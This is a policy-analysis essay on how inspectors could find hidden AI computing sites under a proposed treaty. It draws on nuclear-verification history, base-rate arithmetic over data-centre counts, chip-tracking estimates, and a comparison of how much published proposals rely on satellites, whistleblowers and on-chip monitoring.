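The lack of a tracer would make it harder to prove what a hidden computing site had done, more than it would hinder finding the site. A computing site releases nothing like krypton-85, but krypton did not supply the first clue to any of the twelve nuclear sites in the count. Uranium particles were much more valuable as proof. Inspectors found them at Kalaye Electric and al-Kibar even after the owners had altered or demolished the buildings. If a state emptied a computing hall before inspectors arrived, the remaining thick cables and cooling pipes would suggest a data centre, but swabbing the walls would reveal nothing about what its owner had computed.

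The draft treaty says, surely correctly, that anyone standing inside a large data centre will know what it is, so inspectors who arrived in time could identify one. That would be enough if the treaty banned undeclared chips, whatever their use. If it banned only certain training runs, inspectors would need records of past work, which the owner could have deleted. A treaty that bans undeclared data centres is therefore much easier to enforce than one that requires proof of what happened inside them. The IAEA had a similar difficulty at Fordow, where it could prove that the site was an enrichment plant but not what Iran meant to do with it.

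### One site among many

Suppose there is exactly one undeclared AI site in the world, and that analysts flag 90 per cent of such sites and 5 per cent of lawful data centres, the same imaginary rates as in the example of Bayes' rule. The 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325. At the upper figure, the chance that a flagged site is the hidden one is:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05 × 1,324) ≈ 0.013

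| Data centres to search | Lawful sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is the hidden one |
|---|---|---|
| 335 (above 10 MW, low estimate) | 17 | 5% |
| 1,325 (above 10 MW, high estimate) | 66 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 (above 0.1 MW, low estimate) | 500 | 0.2% |
| 30,000 (above 0.1 MW, high estimate) | 1,500 | 0.06% |

A flag on its own is poor evidence in every row, but the number of places inspectors would have to visit matters more in practice. Sixty-six visits are feasible if governments consent to them. Fifteen hundred would take years, and the owner of a small site could move the chips in the meantime. The true numbers are higher, because the 2023 estimate is out of date and leaves out bitcoin mines, smelters and other heavy users of electricity. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted one.

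Declarations would help far more than sharper pictures. If owners declared 95 per cent of the 1,325 large sites and inspectors confirmed them, about 66 would remain, and a flag on one of those would be right 22 per cent of the time. If they did the same for the 30,000 smaller sites, 1,500 would remain, and a flag would still be right only about 1 per cent of the time. Narrowing that search would require other methods, the most promising of which is tracking the chips.

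### Counting chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how many AI chips someone could be hiding. Of 20.2 million chips produced, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

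The limit is not very reassuring, because a million chips would fill ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred sites of 10,000. It also holds only if somebody has checked that the traced chips are where their owners say they are. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and a government could order a known company to move some of its chips to a secret hall.

Even a very good audit could miss a large number of chips. The IAEA's audit of South Africa's enriched uranium was accurate only to within about 5 per cent. The same relative error in a count of 20.2 million chips is about a million chips. An audit would have to be accurate to within 0.05 per cent to reveal that 10,000 were missing. Chips are easier to account for than uranium, however, because an inspector can count them and a manufacturer can give each a serial number, whereas some uranium always sticks to the inside of the pipes.

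Purchasing records are also less revealing for AI chips than they were for Pakistan's plant at Kahuta. An order for centrifuge bellows was suspicious in itself, so investigators needed only a few such orders to expose the plant. But lawful customers buy AI chips by the million, so an investigator has to look for chips missing from the declared total, which requires a nearly complete list of all the others.

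But such a list is much more feasible for chips than it was for centrifuge parts. A. Q. Khan's buyers could choose among engineering firms all over Europe, whereas one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter. They therefore recommend both tracking chips and hunting for data centres, but they give priority to tracking chips. According to the draft treaty, even a classified government project has probably bought its chips through a channel that left records.

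Smuggling weakens that argument. The draft treaty itself estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The argument is weaker still for a country with its own chip industry, because the records that could expose the project would belong to the government running it. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for the most advanced chips today, which is probably right given the size and complexity of such factories. But a government would not need a secret factory if a known one could leave some of its output unrecorded. Inspectors would have to count chips at the factory, as the IAEA measures uranium at declared plants.

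If new chips could be kept out of hidden sites, those sites would have only chips made before the treaty, and these would wear out. Meanwhile, falling computing requirements would make each surviving chip more useful to a cheat, so the inspectors' task would slowly become easier only if the limits on research also held.

### How confident the proposals are

The draft treaty is the most optimistic about satellites. Its reasoning is that sites with more than 10,000 chips occupy large buildings, need electrical substations and give off distinctive heat, and that anyone who buried the power lines would have to dig for a long time in view of satellites. It rates methods by how useful they would be for checking on another country:

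| Method | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking sales | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | No rating |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | No rating | No rating |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
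| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |

These ratings are judgements, and nobody has tested them against a government that was trying to hide computation. The claim about heat is doubtful at 10,000 chips, given Landsat's record at Yongbyon. The rating for whistleblowers is also surprisingly high for sites of 100 chips, since a handful of people could run one.

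Scher and Thiergart, writing a year earlier, thought a state could probably hide each of several 5,000-chip sites. Aaron Scher is the first author of both works, which conflict less than they seem to because 5,000 chips is below the size at which the draft treaty relies on satellites. The commentary on the draft treaty also concedes that a secret project may be hard for states to detect, especially inside a military base, so it adds whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

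Koopmanschap and Barten take a middle position. If the owner is not hiding anything, they expect searchers to find most sites with at least about 10,000 chips, but far fewer smaller ones. If the owner is hiding the site, they cannot rule out that one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would escape detection, although they think hiding one near the upper end of that range would be difficult. They divide enforcement into keeping declared chips from misuse, controlling new chips and finding hidden ones. As smaller numbers of chips begin to matter, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two. They admit they have studied concealment too little. The case of Al-Kibar supports their caution, because its disguise misled specialists who knew what a reactor should look like.

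Baker and colleagues rely least on satellites. Of their six "layers" of verification, each meant to provide substantial assurance by itself, three use equipment in or attached to the chips. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, all of which governments could start using soon. Satellite images and public information are only supplements. This fits the nuclear count reasonably well, since in the main version of the count human sources supplied at least as many first clues as imagery. But Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three human layers unclear. Whistleblower programs depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie without being caught.

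The draft treaty would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. No proposal claims that satellites could find a group that small. By the draft's calculation, 100 chips could reach its strictest training limit in about four months. For sites of this size, the treaty would depend almost entirely on chip records and informants.

The nuclear system had decades to correct its failures. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes sudden improvements after shocks, as when inspectors gained wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's covert program and governments began combining trade and shipping data after they exposed Khan's network. A search for hidden computing would start without that experience. It could borrow the satellites and some of the methods, but it might not be properly tested until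 the first serious violation.

How much uncertainty to accept is a political decision, as Daley illustrates with the negotiations for a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Soviet Union and the United States argued about inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven, and neither based its number on seismology. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.
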